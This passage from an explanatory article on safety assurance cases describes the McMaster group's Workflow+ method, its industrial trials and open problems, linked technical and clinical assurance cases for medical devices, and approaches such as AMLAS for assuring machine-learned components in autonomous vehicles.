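If a car has forty hazards, translating the instance directly into an argument produces forty versions of the same claim. Annable and colleagues found that the argument was becoming cluttered even in a toy example, and that any change to the system's details also changed the argument.

Workflow+ treats the metamodel as the plan and the instance as its execution. The argument therefore contains one claim about all the hazards, and the details of each mitigation stay in the hazard analysis. Similarly, test plans and results stay in the test documents, and the argument contains the claims that the engineers planned every test adequately and that the system passed them all. Small local arguments in Toulmin's style sit between the evidence and the lowest claims. They contain the context, assumptions and reasoning that new information might overturn.

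In *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026) turn this into general principles for structuring information, which they consider relevant to any kind of assurance case. They name two major obstacles to better arguments: the habit of including unnecessary system detail and the lack of a workable, systematic way to generate arguments.

The speakers in 2024 said that this loses nothing, because readers can follow the links to the details. The details are still there, but a reviewer may be less likely to notice them. "Every hazard has an adequate mitigation" reads the same whether all forty hazards have engineered protections or one of them relies on a warning in the owner's manual. The cluttered version would have shown that warning directly.

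### Experience with industry, and what remained unfinished

In a 2020 tutorial, *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, Annable, Askarpour and colleagues report using Workflow+ to analyse safety-critical components of autonomous vehicles. They say, based on their partners' feedback, that it can model ad hoc industrial processes systematically and makes changes easier to trace. In *Generating Assurance Cases Using Workflow+ Models* (2022), Annable, Chiang and colleagues discuss what they call an "initial evaluation" of its use in practice.

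Paige and colleagues describe several occasions during the project when discussions showed that domain experts and Workflow+ users had understood the same model differently. Diskin and colleagues had expected models to avoid the ambiguity of natural language, but the text in the models' boxes is still natural language.

Chiang found a related problem when testing the editor on the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. One clause, numbered like the other steps, seemed only to announce that the analysis had begun. The standard also left unclear what belonged inside the boundary of an "item", the system under analysis, so Chiang pieced together an interpretation from three of its volumes. Building the model exposed these gaps, but another engineer could reasonably have filled them differently, so two manufacturers could each conform to a different model of the same standard.

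In their 2024 talk, Annable and colleagues listed three things they were still adding:

- support for product families, including a way to track which parts of the process and argument different versions share;
- a way to package data, which engineers need in small pieces for tracing but must also group by component, partly because some components come from suppliers;
- a method for generating arguments semi-automatically.

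Product families were the reason for having a template, so it matters that Workflow+ did not yet support them properly. The item on generating arguments also qualifies the title of the 2022 paper. According to Paige and colleagues, prototype tools could by then record an instance, check its constraints and determine whether the associated arguments held. Generating an assurance case was a systematic procedure with some software support, but much of the work was still manual.

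The top of the argument was missing too. Each process produces its own fragment of argument, and the speakers said they had not implemented a specific way to combine the fragments into a case that the system is safe. They were considering the Overarching Properties, three conditions described by Michael Holloway of NASA: the specified behaviour is what people need (intent), the system behaves as specified (correctness), and anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). These closely resemble G2 and G3 in the pump template. The group had left that template's reasoning node, R1, as a placeholder nine years earlier.

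### Two linked cases for a medical device

The group's recent medical work deals with platforms that have several clinical uses. In *Linking Medical Device Assurance Cases*, de Moraes Machado and colleagues (2025) argue that a single large assurance case is prone to inconsistencies when a manufacturer builds a product line on one platform. They split the case into a technological assurance case, which covers the safety of the system without considering clinical effects on patients, and a clinical assurance case, which covers the safety of one application.

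The division creates a new risk that someone will change a technical claim on which a clinical case depends. The researchers therefore propose a metamodel of the links between the cases, as part of TACTICS (Traceable Assurance Cases for Trustworthy Integrated Compliance and Safety). If a manufacturer raised a device's maximum power output, for instance, it could use the links to find the clinical cases that relied on the old limit. The paper presents the process conceptually, using one medical system as an example.

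### Machine-learned components

The McMaster group does not appear to have published a template for machine-learned components. In its paper on autonomous vehicles, the group points out that a fully self-driving car has no driver to take over when something fails, so the car must achieve a higher level of safety. But the worked example is the ordinary ISO 26262 risk rating, and the paper doesn't specify what evidence a manufacturer should provide about training data or a trained model.

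In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages (scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment) and provides a GSN argument pattern for each. That year Robin Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard also published *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which covers hazard analysis, learned components and their safety monitors, and changes to the system. In the McMaster group's terms, both are closer to sets of patterns than to a complete template.

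AMLAS already specifies activities, their outputs and the arguments based on them, so it should be fairly easy to express in Workflow+. The acceptance criteria would be much harder to set. A metamodel can require a reviewer to confirm that the training data adequately represent the roads where a car will drive, but experts would first have to agree on what counts as adequate. They have far less experience with similar systems than with conventional brakes.
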